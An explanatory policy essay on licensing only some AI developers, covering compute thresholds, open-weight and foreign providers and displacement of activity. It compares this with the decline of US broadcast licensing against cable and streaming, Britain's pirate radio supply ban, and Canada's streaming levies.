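# Licensing only some AI providers: regulatory asymmetry and displacement

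## What an AI licence is, and who can remain outside it

An AI licence is permission from a public authority to train or release a powerful AI model. Doing either without a licence is unlawful, and the authority can attach conditions to the licence or revoke it. Aviation, drug manufacture, nuclear power and banking are licensed in roughly this way. Proposals to license AI usually cover only some of the companies that make it, mostly those with the largest models. This creates a regulatory asymmetry, in which providers whose services can replace one another have different legal duties. It may also cause displacement, in which activity moves from providers who need a licence to providers who do not.

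A rule based on the amount of computation used in training can treat two models of about the same ability differently. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations should go through a federal evaluation programme. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a developer that skipped the programme would pay $1,000,000 for every day the model ran without government clearance. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, while another, with cleaner data and a better training method, gets about the same ability from 0.9 × 10²⁶. Releasing without clearance would cost the first company about $30 million a month. The second could release its model the day training ended, without going through the programme. Someone who wants help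 breaking into a computer network cares only whether a model can help, so the rule's benefit depends partly on whether such people switch to the second model.

### Licences and their near relatives

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a common pattern in licensed industries, in which a company gets government permission before it starts, reports to the government regularly, and follows rules that make the activity safer. The permission can apply to the company or to the activity, and it can be required at different stages. A deployment licence covers wide release, as with drugs, while a development licence covers training. The paper argues that a deployment licence alone may not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release, staff and paid testers use it before the public does, and some developers may never release the model, only what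 they make with it.

Registration is weaker than a licence. The developer notifies the authority and follows the general rules, but can release its system without waiting for permission, whereas under a licence it must wait until the authority approves. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, was closer to registration than to licensing. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, lists registration, a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit among the duties of large developers. State laws in California, New York and Illinois also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

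Drafters do not always distinguish licensing from registration. The framework for an AI law on Senator Blumenthal's website proposes a licensing regime in a heading. The next sentence would require companies to "register" with an oversight body, and the one after that includes registering information about models among the licensing requirements. A reader could take the framework to propose either licensing or registration.

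Some schemes require approval of each model. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments performed on it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft this way. In Salvador's version for AI, a company planning a very large training run would first need authorisation to train. During training, the regulator would list requirements and the company would plan experiments to meet each one. The company would then run the experiments and, if the model passed, receive a document stating the conditions for deploying it lawfully. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat approval as licensing and certification combined, and consider it at three stages: training, publication of the model's weights, and access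 through a developer's service. Such an approval is a licence for one product, because releasing the product without it is unlawful.

A government can get some of the same effect without a statute. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that President Donald Trump had signed an executive order to establish voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) had described a bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing" the administration's current approach. A voluntary review works like a licence when developers will not release a model without a favourable answer, but it does not constrain a developer who never submits a model for review.

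### How a model reaches its users

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, but can find dangerous abilities only later, through testing. Anderljung and colleagues proposed it as a first way to identify the models that matter, but said the definition should eventually include more than compute, because good data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model.

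Training produces a large set of numbers called the model's parameters, or weights. The weights of a closed model stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests to a service. The developer can refuse a request, look for signs of abuse, or cut a user off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them, and alter them, for example to remove the model's refusals. A host is a company that runs a model for other people, whether or not it developed the model.

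A regulator's strongest threat is to withdraw a licence, which can shut down a closed service but cannot recall a model file that thousands of people have already copied.

Open-weight models often come with a "licence" in the copyright sense, a set of terms from the developer about permitted uses. Anderljung and colleagues give the Responsible AI License as an example. These are private terms, and a developer can attach them whether or not a public authority has allowed the release.

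### Four groups outside the licence

*Open-weight developers* may be formally covered by the law. Some early advocates of licensing wanted them covered. Anderljung and colleagues cite Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who wanted rules under which tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world". But a licence applies to the developer, at or before release. After an open release, many others operate the model, and some make altered versions. The AI researcher Gary Marcus gave senators a related example in May 2023, involving software built around a model. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Marcus said that a few weeks after OpenAI introduced plugins for its chatbot ChatGPT, somebody had built Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets AI systems access source code and the internet. Auto-GPT,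 which Marcus found frightening, was not made by OpenAI, the company any regulator would have thought of first.

*Foreign developers* are easy to include in a statute, but it is hard to collect a fine from a company with no staff, money or servers in the country. The summary of the FRONTIER Act by the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026), for example, defines a frontier developer as any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations. At the same 2023 hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham told the witnesses that without action on "the China part of it, you'll never quite get this right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that a world organisation might not be necessary but that some set of controls would need global effect. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework turned to export controls and sanctions against rival states,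 which limit what leaves the United States but do not license foreign models that Americans download.

*Firms below the threshold* are outside because lawmakers chose to exempt them. The threshold may be based on compute, money or both. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft of June 2026 counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify "large" frontier developers. A statement published by the Office of Congressman Obernolte gives a reason for such exemptions, praising the FRONTIER Act for sparing "smaller innovators" from "unnecessary federal red tape". Anderljung and colleagues had the same worry about new entrants but suggested subsidies instead, to help smaller organisations bear the cost of complying. The choice matters for displacement because an exemption,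 unlike a subsidy, creates a place for activity to go.

Unlike the other groups, *firms that ignore the law* are subject to the licence requirement. Salvador puts unsanctioned deployment first among the challenges for approval regulation and gives internal use as the example. Even a respectable company can hold approval for one model and run another, unapproved, for its own staff. Moving the threshold would not stop this, so the authority has to find the activity and penalise it.

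The groups overlap. A foreign company that publishes the weights of a model just under the threshold belongs to three of them, and a total of activity outside the licence should count it only once. Overlap also makes gaps harder to close, because lowering the threshold would still leave the company abroad and its weights on other people's machines.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The natural objection to a partial licence is that activity will just move elsewhere. This objection combines three claims: that activity moves, that the licence caused the move, and that the move raises total harm. Some invented numbers help to distinguish them.

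Suppose that in the year after a licence takes effect in a country, requests to licensed services fall from 100 million to 94 million a day, while requests to unlicensed models rise from 10 million to 20 million. At most 6 million of the added unlicensed requests can have moved from licensed services. The other 4 million must have another source, such as new users, so looking only at unlicensed growth would overstate the movement.

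Displacement includes only the activity that moved because of the licence. Suppose a similar country of the same size had no licence, and the same closed services there lost 4 million requests a day to open-weight models, which had become cheaper. Displacement would then be about 2 million of the 6 million requests lost in the first country. A licence can also displace activity when unlicensed use stays flat, if that use would otherwise have shrunk.

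Measuring harm requires different evidence from measuring displacement. The 2 million requests that moved might be for recipes and homework help, or they might be requests that licensed services had begun to refuse and that now go to models nobody monitors. Total harm also depends on the 94 million requests that stayed. If the licence made those safer, total harm can fall despite the displacement. But harm can rise even when few people leave, if they are the dangerous ones and the licence's conditions achieved little.

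Evidence that activity moved is not enough to show that the licence backfired, because the activity might have left anyway. But even a departure that the licence did not cause shrinks the share of the market that the licence protects.

### Where the proposal came from

Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI would have needed a licence, was an early advocate of AI licensing in Congress. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. According to Tech Policy Press, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before deployment, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape. Senator Lindsey Graham had already made the comparison with nuclear power,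 where nobody can build a plant without a licence.

When Senator Mazie Hirono pressed him, Altman said the scheme was meant for AI approaching artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, rather than for the models of 2023. Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency. She allowed that some tools might "potentially" need a licence, but preferred rules about risky uses. Such rules would have different gaps, because they apply to whoever uses the model, regardless of who built it. Hirono doubted they would be enough, since the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

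*Frontier AI Regulation* came out the same year, and its two dozen contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It compared voluntary self-certification, enforcement by a supervisory authority, and licensing. To Anderljung and colleagues, self-certification alone seemed insufficient, and a supervisory authority punishes only after the fact. Even so, they reserved licensing for "the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence suggests a risk of large-scale harm and other approaches appear inadequate. They thought that licensing the systems of the day could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also conceded that their definition of frontier AI was not precise enough for a regulator to use.

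Blumenthal and Hawley released a broader framework on 8 September 2023 (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). It named GPT-4, an OpenAI model already in public use, as an example of what it would cover, along with models for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. A developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit companies seeking licences.

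The industry's enthusiasm did not last. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman and three other technology executives urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*. Fortune (2025) described Altman's testimony as "worlds away" from his testimony in 2023. He now said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", according to an account that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Hawley and Blumenthal still carried on with the bill that would fine developers by the day.

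In early December 2026, Congress was considering three frontier AI bills, one of them still a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They describe only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

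## How broadcast licensing lost its reach in the United States

Licensing has covered only part of American television since cable systems first appeared in the late 1940s. A company that broadcasts over the air needs a federal licence, which imposes duties about what it shows. A company that sends the same programmes by cable or over the internet has far fewer duties. In the 1970s, three broadcast networks had roughly nine-tenths of the evening audience. In August 2026, all broadcasters together had 17.5% of the time Americans spent watching television. Most of the evidence points to causes other than the duties, though an opponent of partial AI licensing might cite the decline as proof that duties drive audiences away.

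### A free frequency in return for duties

Two radio stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. A 1912 law required stations to have a licence, but in 1926 a court ruled that the government could not punish a station for leaving its assigned frequency. Stations then changed frequency and raised their power as they liked. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a commission to decide who could broadcast, where, and on what frequency. It had to base these decisions on the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The Communications Act of 1934 gave the job to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which still applies that standard.

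In a public notice to broadcasters, the FCC (2026) described the arrangement as an exchange. A station gets exclusive use of a frequency in its area without paying the government. To show the value of that use, the FCC cited an auction of television frequencies for wireless broadband that raised $19.8 billion, of which $10.05 billion went to broadcasters.

In return, a station must serve its local community. It must publish lists of the issues it covered, with the time, date, length and title of each programme. It must offer rival candidates for office equal opportunities to appear, and it must not broadcast hoaxes, indecency or distorted news. The FCC can fine a station that breaks the rules, renew its licence for a shorter term, or order a hearing that may end in the loss of the licence.

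Calling the frequencies free is a little misleading, because many owners bought their station from an earlier owner at a price that included the frequency. Still, stations had good reason to accept the duties of a license while a frequency was the only way to reach a television set.

*Tilling the Vast Wasteland*, a 2013 Harvard Law Review note that argues for stronger duties on cable, calls the broadcast licensing bargain "a raw deal for the viewing public". Its title comes from FCC chairman Newton Minow, who told broadcasters in 1961 that their programmes were a "vast wasteland". The note also quotes a description of the FCC's licence renewals as "postcard" renewals, far less searching than the negotiations between cable companies and city governments.

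### The scarcity argument

The First Amendment to the US Constitution normally stops the government from telling a publisher what to publish. Broadcasting became an exception because frequencies are scarce.

In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld FCC rules that limited the national networks' control over local stations. The Court wrote that, unlike other means of expression, "radio inherently is not available to all". More people wanted to broadcast than the available frequencies could carry, so the FCC had to choose among them, and the Court allowed it to consider more than interference when it did.

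*Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) extended the argument to what a station said. A Pennsylvania station had broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook. Cook asked for free time to reply, and when the station refused, the FCC ordered it to comply. The Supreme Court sided with the FCC without dissent. It reasoned that nobody has a constitutional right to monopolise a frequency, so the government may require a licensee to share its frequency with others. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers.

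The economist Ronald Coase had already attacked the scarcity argument in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). Land and labour are also scarce, he pointed out, and markets allocate them by price. He argued that demand for frequencies far exceeded supply partly because the government gave them away. If the government defined and sold rights to frequencies, it would not need to judge anyone's programmes. The auction that the FCC cites as proof of the frequencies' value also supports Coase's argument, because it shows that the government can sell them.

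Scarcity can mean that viewers have few sources to choose from, or that more people want a frequency than can have one. Cable and the internet have ended the first kind for most households but not the second. The FCC's 2026 notice relies on the second kind, because when the government gives a company a television channel, it excludes everyone else from that channel. That remains true, but exclusion is much less limiting than it was in 1969, because someone who cannot get a channel can now upload a programme to YouTube.

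### The FCC's attempts to hold back cable

According to *Tilling the Vast Wasteland*, cable began in the 1940s, when people in rural parts of Arkansas, Oregon and Pennsylvania put up shared antennas to improve poor broadcast reception. The first cable customers paid to watch licensed stations. In 1958 the FCC decided that cable was outside its authority.

The FCC changed its mind when cable systems started importing stations from other cities. A San Diego broadcaster, for example, complained that local cable companies were bringing in Los Angeles stations and taking its audience. In 1966 the FCC barred cable systems in the hundred largest markets from importing distant stations unless they could show that doing so would serve the public interest. The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's authority over cable in the San Diego case, *United States v. Southwestern Cable* (1968). Cable used no scarce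 frequencies to reach its customers, so the FCC justified regulating it by citing its own responsibility for broadcasting, which cable might damage.

These restrictions did not last. In 1977 a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's limits on the films and sports that pay channels could show, because the FCC had not shown that the harm the limits were meant to prevent was real. In 1979 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made cable companies set aside channels for the public, schools and local government, holding that such a duty had to come from Congress. The FCC dropped its limits on distant stations in 1980.

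Cable was still partly regulated. A cable company typically needs a franchise from a local authority, often for ten to fifteen years, to lay its lines under public streets. The Cable Act of 1984 let those authorities demand the public channels that the Court had stopped the FCC from requiring. But a franchise covers the company that owns the lines, and a channel such as HBO or ESPN could sell its programmes to cable companies across the country without a broadcast licence.

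In 1992 Congress required cable companies to use up to a third of their channels for local broadcast stations, a duty known as must-carry. Cable companies sued. In the first *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* decision (1994), the Supreme Court gave cable stronger constitutional protection than broadcasting because cable did not share broadcasting's scarcity of frequencies. In 1997 the Court upheld must-carry, by five votes to four, as a way to preserve local stations. The government could therefore require cable companies to carry licensed stations, but it could not rely on scarcity to justify applying broadcasting's content rules to cable.

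### The end of the fairness doctrine

The duty that Fred Cook relied on was part of a wider policy called the fairness doctrine. Since 1949 the FCC had required stations to give reasonable time to controversial public issues and to present different views on them. Journalists complained that this discouraged coverage, because a station that avoided a controversial subject was less likely to face demands for reply time.

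By the 1980s the FCC agreed with critics of the fairness doctrine. FCC chairman Mark Fowler thought of television as an ordinary consumer product, "a toaster with pictures". In a 1985 report, the FCC concluded that the doctrine discouraged discussion and that viewers now had enough other sources. It stopped enforcing the doctrine in 1987, in a case about a station in Syracuse, New York, although *Tilling the Vast Wasteland* dates the end to the 1985 report. The FCC removed the last mentions of the doctrine from its rules in 2011.

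In the same decade, the FCC also stopped requiring stations to formally survey their communities' needs and to produce a minimum share of their non-network programmes locally. These changes narrowed the regulatory asymmetry between broadcasting and cable by reducing the duties of licensed stations, though the ban on indecency remained.

### One scene, different rules

Obscenity, which roughly means hard-core pornography, is illegal on any channel. Indecency is a broader category of sexual or excretory material that the FCC considers patently offensive by broadcasting standards. Broadcast stations may air indecent material only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

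In February 2003 ABC's police drama *NYPD Blue* showed a woman's naked buttocks for about seven seconds. The episode aired at 10 p.m. in the Eastern time zone but at 9 p.m. in the Central and Mountain zones. In 2008 the FCC fined 45 Central and Mountain stations $27,500 each, a total of about $1.24 million. It did not fine the Eastern stations that showed the scene at 10 p.m. A cable channel or website could have shown it at four in the afternoon without being fined. The Supreme Court cancelled the fines in 2012 because the FCC had not warned broadcasters that such a brief scene could count as indecent, but it left the indecency rule in place.

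The different treatment goes back to *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). On a weekday afternoon, a New York radio station had broadcast a George Carlin comedy routine about words that nobody could say on the air, and a man who heard it with his young son complained. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the FCC could act against the station, because broadcasting was "uniquely pervasive" and children could easily come across it. Unlike scarcity, this justification could in principle cover cable, which many children also watch.

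The Court nevertheless declined to extend it that far. A 1996 law required cable companies to scramble sexually explicit channels completely or show them only late at night, because imperfect scrambling let non-subscribers see and hear some of the programming. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Court struck down that requirement, again by five to four. Unlike a broadcaster, a cable company could block a channel in a single home if the household asked, so Congress had no need to restrict what everyone else could watch.

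The main internet case was *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), which struck down a law that made it a crime to send or display indecent material online where minors could see it. The Court found that people seldom come across such material online by accident, and that sites had no affordable way to check ages, so the law would have kept adults from speech they were entitled to. It also found no scarcity, because the internet offered "relatively unlimited, low-cost capacity for communication of all kinds". The Court has since allowed more regulation, and in 2025 it let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites, but a mainstream streaming service can still show the *NYPD Blue* scene at any hour.

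### Where the viewers went

*Tilling the Vast Wasteland* cites estimates by the ratings company Nielsen that more than 60% of American households received television by wired cable around 2011, and that only about 10% would rely on broadcast signals alone by the end of 2012. These figures measure how households received television, but many cable subscribers still watched broadcast stations through cable. Measuring how much viewing the broadcast duties cover requires data on which channels people watched.

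Nielsen has published monthly shares of viewing time on television sets since 2021. The first edition covered May 2021, when cable had 39%, streaming 26% and broadcasting 25%. By spring 2024 cable had fallen to 29% and broadcasting to 22% (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025 streaming passed broadcasting and cable combined for the first time, and in June broadcasting fell below 20% for the first time (Fortune, 2025).

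Sport and school holidays change the shares of TV viewing from month to month. In July 2026 broadcasting had 19.5%, more than cable's 18.7%, which Nielsen's *TV Usage Kicks Usual Summer Slowdown, Fueled by World Cup and Streaming* (2026) attributes to the football World Cup. Comparing the same month in different years is safer. MediaPost's *August Nielsens* gives the August figures for 2024 and 2025, and Rijo's *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge* (2026) gives those for 2026, the newest available.

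| Share of US television viewing | Broadcast | Cable | Streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 22% | 26.3% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 19.1% | 22.5% | 46.4% |
| August 2026 | 17.5% | 18.9% | 49.6% |

The remaining 14% in August 2026 was other use of the television set, such as games and DVDs. Rijo notes that streaming's share rose between July and August 2026 even though people spent 3.2% less time streaming, because total television use fell by 4.4%.

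Nielsen sells its audience data to media companies and advertisers whose business depends on it, and its method is disputed. MediaPost's *Why Nielsen Keeps Publishing 'The Gouge'* (2026), an opinion column in a trade publication for advertisers, accuses Nielsen of knowingly publishing figures that exaggerate streaming's dominance. Nielsen is changing its method, so figures from September 2026 on will not be directly comparable with earlier ones. The figures would need a very large correction to show broadcasting in its old position.

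In *The Gauge*, Nielsen counts a live broadcast channel as broadcasting even when people watch it through an app that carries conventional channels. But when the Spanish-language network Telemundo also showed its World Cup matches on Peacock, a streaming service with the same owner, Nielsen counted that viewing toward Peacock's total. Some of broadcasting's lost audience therefore went to the broadcasters' own streaming services, which are outside the licensed part of their business. Disney, which owns ABC, had 4.8% of all viewing in August 2026 through Disney+, Hulu and its sports service ESPN+.

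### Did the duties drive viewers away?

No experiment can show whether the duties were the main cause of broadcasting's decline, because every station had them and no similar country went through the same half-century without them. But if they were the main cause, broadcasting should have declined faster than rivals without them, and it should have recovered somewhat when the FCC removed the duties.

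Cable is a useful comparison because its channels mostly follow a fixed schedule, as broadcast channels do, but have no duty to serve a local community and no indecency rule. Between August 2024 and August 2026, broadcasting lost about 20% of its share of viewing, while cable lost about 28%. Since May 2021, broadcasting has lost about 30% and cable about half. The comparison is imperfect, because broadcasting is free to watch and has much of the most popular live sport, while cable subscriptions are expensive. It also misses viewers who left decades ago because of the duties and never came back. Still, the recent losses look like a problem with scheduled television in general, and the duties do little to explain them.

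Broadcasting kept losing viewers to cable after the fairness doctrine and other duties ended in the 1980s. It might have lost them faster with the doctrine in place, but if the doctrine had been a major cause of the decline, one would expect some recovery after it ended, and there is no sign of one.

Households first moved from free broadcast television to cable to get a clearer picture and many more channels. They had to pay a monthly bill for it, so price cannot explain that move. Price has probably mattered more in the recent move from cable to streaming, since YouTube is free and a household can subscribe to Netflix for a month without buying a bundle of channels.

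Streaming's other advantage is that viewers can start any programme when they like. A broadcast station sends one signal to everyone in its area, so it could not offer this over the air even if it had no duties.

YouTube's popularity is also poor evidence that viewers were escaping content rules. It had 15.8% of viewing in August 2026, almost as much as all of broadcasting, yet its own rules prohibit pornography and restrict nudity.

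Part of the shortage of channels that made cable attractive came from the way the FCC distributed licences, and had little to do with its rules about programmes. In 1952 the FCC adopted a national plan for television channels that spread stations among many towns so that each could have local service. This left most cities with only a few strong channels. A plan built around large regional stations could have given more people a wider choice, and cable would have had less to offer.

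The duties did drive out some programmes. In 2004 the FCC proposed to fine the radio company Clear Channel $495,000 over a broadcast by Howard Stern, a popular host known for sexual humour, and Clear Channel dropped the show. That October Stern announced he would move to Sirius, a subscription satellite service, and he began there in 2006. Satellite radio companies also need FCC licences for their frequencies, but the FCC does not apply the indecency rule to subscription services. Stern blamed the FCC for the move, though a contract worth about $500 million must have made it easier. Most listeners did not follow him at once. Sirius had just over 3 million subscribers when he arrived, far fewer than his audience on ordinary radio.

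There is some evidence that the fairness doctrine also affected what stations offered. Thomas Hazlett, a former chief economist of the FCC, and David Sosa found in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997) that news and talk formats spread rapidly on AM radio after the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine. The doctrine's end may not explain all of the growth, because music was moving to FM at the time and AM stations were looking for something else to broadcast.

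This evidence suggests that the duties caused a small part of television's shift and that capacity and on-demand viewing caused most of it, with price important in the later years. The displacement was probably concentrated in the material that the rules targeted, such as explicit comedy and drama, whose departure mattered most to anyone worried about children seeing indecent programmes. The indecency rule now applies to less than a fifth of American viewing.

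### The FCC's current position, and the dispute over it

Under Brendan Carr, whom President Donald Trump nominated, the FCC has tried to revive the old bargain. *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC* (Noveck, 2026) quotes Carr as saying on the Fox Business Network in July 2026 that broadcasters had "struck a deal with the American people". They received free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars and in exchange had to operate in the public interest. The FCC made the same case at length in its May 2026 notice and added that streaming services and cable channels have no such duty, because the government did not choose them and exclude others.

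The same FCC has loosened its limits on the size of broadcasting companies because they now face so much competition. In August 2026, it voted two to one to abolish a rule that barred any company from owning stations reaching more than 39% of the national audience. Law360's *FCC Lifts 39% Broadcast Ownership Cap In Controversial Vote* reports that the Republican majority argued this would help local stations survive. The FCC (2026) justified the repeal by citing "seismic changes in the modern media marketplace". *FCC Sets December Vote to Update Ownership Rules for Local TV, Radio* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that the agency has scheduled a December vote on replacing fixed limits on local ownership with case-by-case review. The FCC has therefore loosened ownership rules because viewers have alternatives, but has not loosened its supervision of content. It can defend this combination, since a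 station still has exclusive use of its frequency even when it has many rivals. It is harder to see why viewers who spend half their viewing time on streaming services need the government to supervise what broadcasters say.

ABC has been the main target. On 28 April 2026, the FCC (2026) ordered Disney to file within 30 days to renew the licences of all eight stations ABC owns, in cities including New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Their renewals were not due to begin until 2028 at the earliest, according to *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026). The official reason was an investigation into whether Disney's diversity programmes broke equal employment rules. The order came shortly after the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel angered Trump with a joke. According to Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026), the FCC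 had not used its power to demand early renewal for more than half a century. However, the FCC's May notice cites a similar order to a company called Bridge News the day before the one to Disney.

Most of the objections have come from groups with a stake in the outcome or a settled view of media regulation. ABC (2026), which stands to lose its licences, argued in a filing that the investigation and the threat of an adverse finding were enough to do the damage, even if the FCC never found a violation. TechFreedom's *TF Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026), from a think tank generally sceptical of media regulation, described the FCC's approach as a new and more arbitrary fairness doctrine. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' legal rights, drew attention to Carr's remark that ABC's choice not to broadcast a speech Trump gave on 16 July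 2026 could count in the decision on its licences. Netflix does not need a licence, so it could ignore the same speech without that risk.

On 25 November 2026, federal judge Loren AliKhan blocked the FCC's early license review for ABC. AliKhan found that ABC was likely to prove that the FCC had retaliated against it for protected speech, and that "this is not a close case". The government had argued that stopping the review would keep the FCC from checking whether ABC was meeting its legal duties. Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that AliKhan refused a broader order against any future threats, formal or informal, because ABC had not said what those might be. The FCC said the ruling against it was wrong on the facts and the law.

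The ruling is preliminary and leaves the public interest standard in force. A few days earlier, Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, had called for the FCC to define that standard, according to *Carr Defends Severs as Gomez Seeks Hard Limits on FCC* (Coats, 2026). Neither the 1927 Act nor the 1934 Act defines it.

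## What regulators did about unlicensed channels, and how far AI is comparable

American courts and lawmakers mostly left cable and streaming outside the duties of broadcast licensing. Other governments tried harder to regulate unlicensed channels. Britain drove offshore radio stations off the air by cutting off their suppliers and advertisers, and Canada, Britain and the European Union have since put some duties on streaming services, with mixed results. These methods work best against a provider that needs customers, suppliers or advertisers within the regulator's reach. That describes many AI companies, but not someone running a downloaded model on their own computer.

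The American arrangement was unusual. In *Blast from the Past?*, Schweizer, Puppis and colleagues (2014) compared 18 Western media systems after most had switched to digital television, which ended the worst of the frequency shortage. Fourteen still required a licence for commercial digital channels broadcast over the air. About half required cable or satellite channels only to notify the regulator, and only New Zealand and the United States generally required neither a licence nor a notification from them.

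### Cutting off the pirate ships

In the early 1960s the BBC had a monopoly on legal radio in Britain and played little pop music, partly because agreements with record companies and musicians limited its use of records. In 1964 Radio Caroline began broadcasting pop from a ship anchored just outside British waters, which then extended three miles from the coast. Other offshore stations followed. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank that disliked the crackdown on these stations, says in *Shutting down pop stations* that they drew far bigger audiences than BBC programmes of live studio music.

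Britain had little power over a foreign ship broadcasting from the high seas, so Parliament targeted the people who kept it running. The *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967*, which became law on 14 July 1967, made it a crime to supply or install a transmitter for a ship while "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" that it would be used for such broadcasts. The Act also made it a crime to bring supplies to the ships or advertise on their stations. On 14 August, the last day before the ban took effect, the stations closed one after another, except for Caroline, which carried on with supplies from the Continent.

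BBC Radio 1, a legal pop station, opened on 30 September, more than six weeks after the closures, so competition from it cannot have caused them. The station was partly a reaction to the pirates, according to Ship Technology's *Pirate radio*, and it hired some of their disc jockeys. Radio 1 probably made the ban easier to sustain, because listeners who had lost their stations could hear much the same music legally.

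Some activity moved abroad. *The Halcyon Days of Offshore Pirate Radio*, a hobbyist's history, recounts that operators hoped to continue with foreign staff, supplies and money, but found this impractical. Caroline lasted until March 1968, when the Dutch company that serviced its ships seized them over unpaid bills. Ireland passed a matching law, the *Broadcasting (Offences) Act, 1968*, that August, and the Netherlands followed in 1974. Caroline returned to sea in 1972 and broadcast on and off until 1990. The ban on supplies remains in a newer statute, and *MGN 366*, a UK government notice to shipping, warns of unlimited fines, two years in prison and confiscation of the vessel. Caroline obtained a licence in 2017 and now broadcasts from land.

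The supply ban therefore closed nearly all the stations within a month of becoming law, without anyone boarding a ship. It was less effective against the one operator that found suppliers in a country without such a law.

### Lighter duties for streaming services in Canada

Under Canada's *Online Streaming Act* (2023), a conventional broadcaster needs a licence or a formal exemption, while an online service needs neither. A company that broadcasts without a licence risks a fine of up to C$250,000 a day. Online services must still follow orders from the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), which can impose penalties of up to C$10 million for a first violation and C$15 million for each later one.

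The CRTC (2023) started with registration. Online services earning at least $10 million a year from broadcasting in Canada had until 28 November 2023 to report who they were, where they were incorporated, how to contact them and what they offered. Netflix, Apple, Google and TikTok accepted this as a light burden, though Meta thought a name and contact details should be enough. The CRTC wanted few exemptions because it would have no information from exempt services and no easy way to contact them, so it could not judge whether they needed regulating.

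Requiring payments was more contentious. In June 2024 the CRTC (2024) required online services with at least $25 million in annual Canadian revenue, and no tie to a Canadian broadcaster, to pay 5% of that revenue into funds for Canadian programmes, music and local news. It expected this to raise $200 million a year. The CRTC counted the combined revenue of each ownership group, which supporters said would remove the incentive to split a company to avoid the rules.

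In May 2026 the CRTC (2026) raised the contribution required from video streaming services to 15% of revenue, including the original 5%. It also planned to cut what private broadcasters must spend on Canadian programmes from between 30% and 45% of revenue to 25%. It wanted contributions to be "equitable, though not necessarily equal". With $200 million in revenue, a broadcaster would spend $50 million instead of $60–90 million, and a streaming service would spend $30 million.

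Streaming services have not paid most of the 5% contribution. Amazon, Apple, Spotify and the Motion Picture Association-Canada challenged it in court, and payments have been on hold since December 2024, according to *Starting Over* (Geist, 2026). Several companies made a first payment anyway, but *Streamers refuse to make scheduled ‘Cancon’ payments under Online Streaming Act* (Legree, 2026) reports that the funds' administrator told the funds to expect no new money by the deadline of 31 August 2026. The Federal Court of Appeal had still not ruled on the challenge.

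The Canadian government abandoned the policy before the court ruled. On 3 June 2026 it told the CRTC to back down from 15% and offered the industry $600 million of public money instead. *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers' financial contributions* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the US ambassador and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the American streaming companies, had both objected to the CRTC's decision. In July a government lawyer told the court that the 5% would be dropped too.

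The concession, if it was one, did not prevent Canada's trade talks with the United States from collapsing in August. The CRTC then announced that it would continue work on rules to make Canadian programmes easier to find on streaming services (Karadeglija, 2026, *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*).

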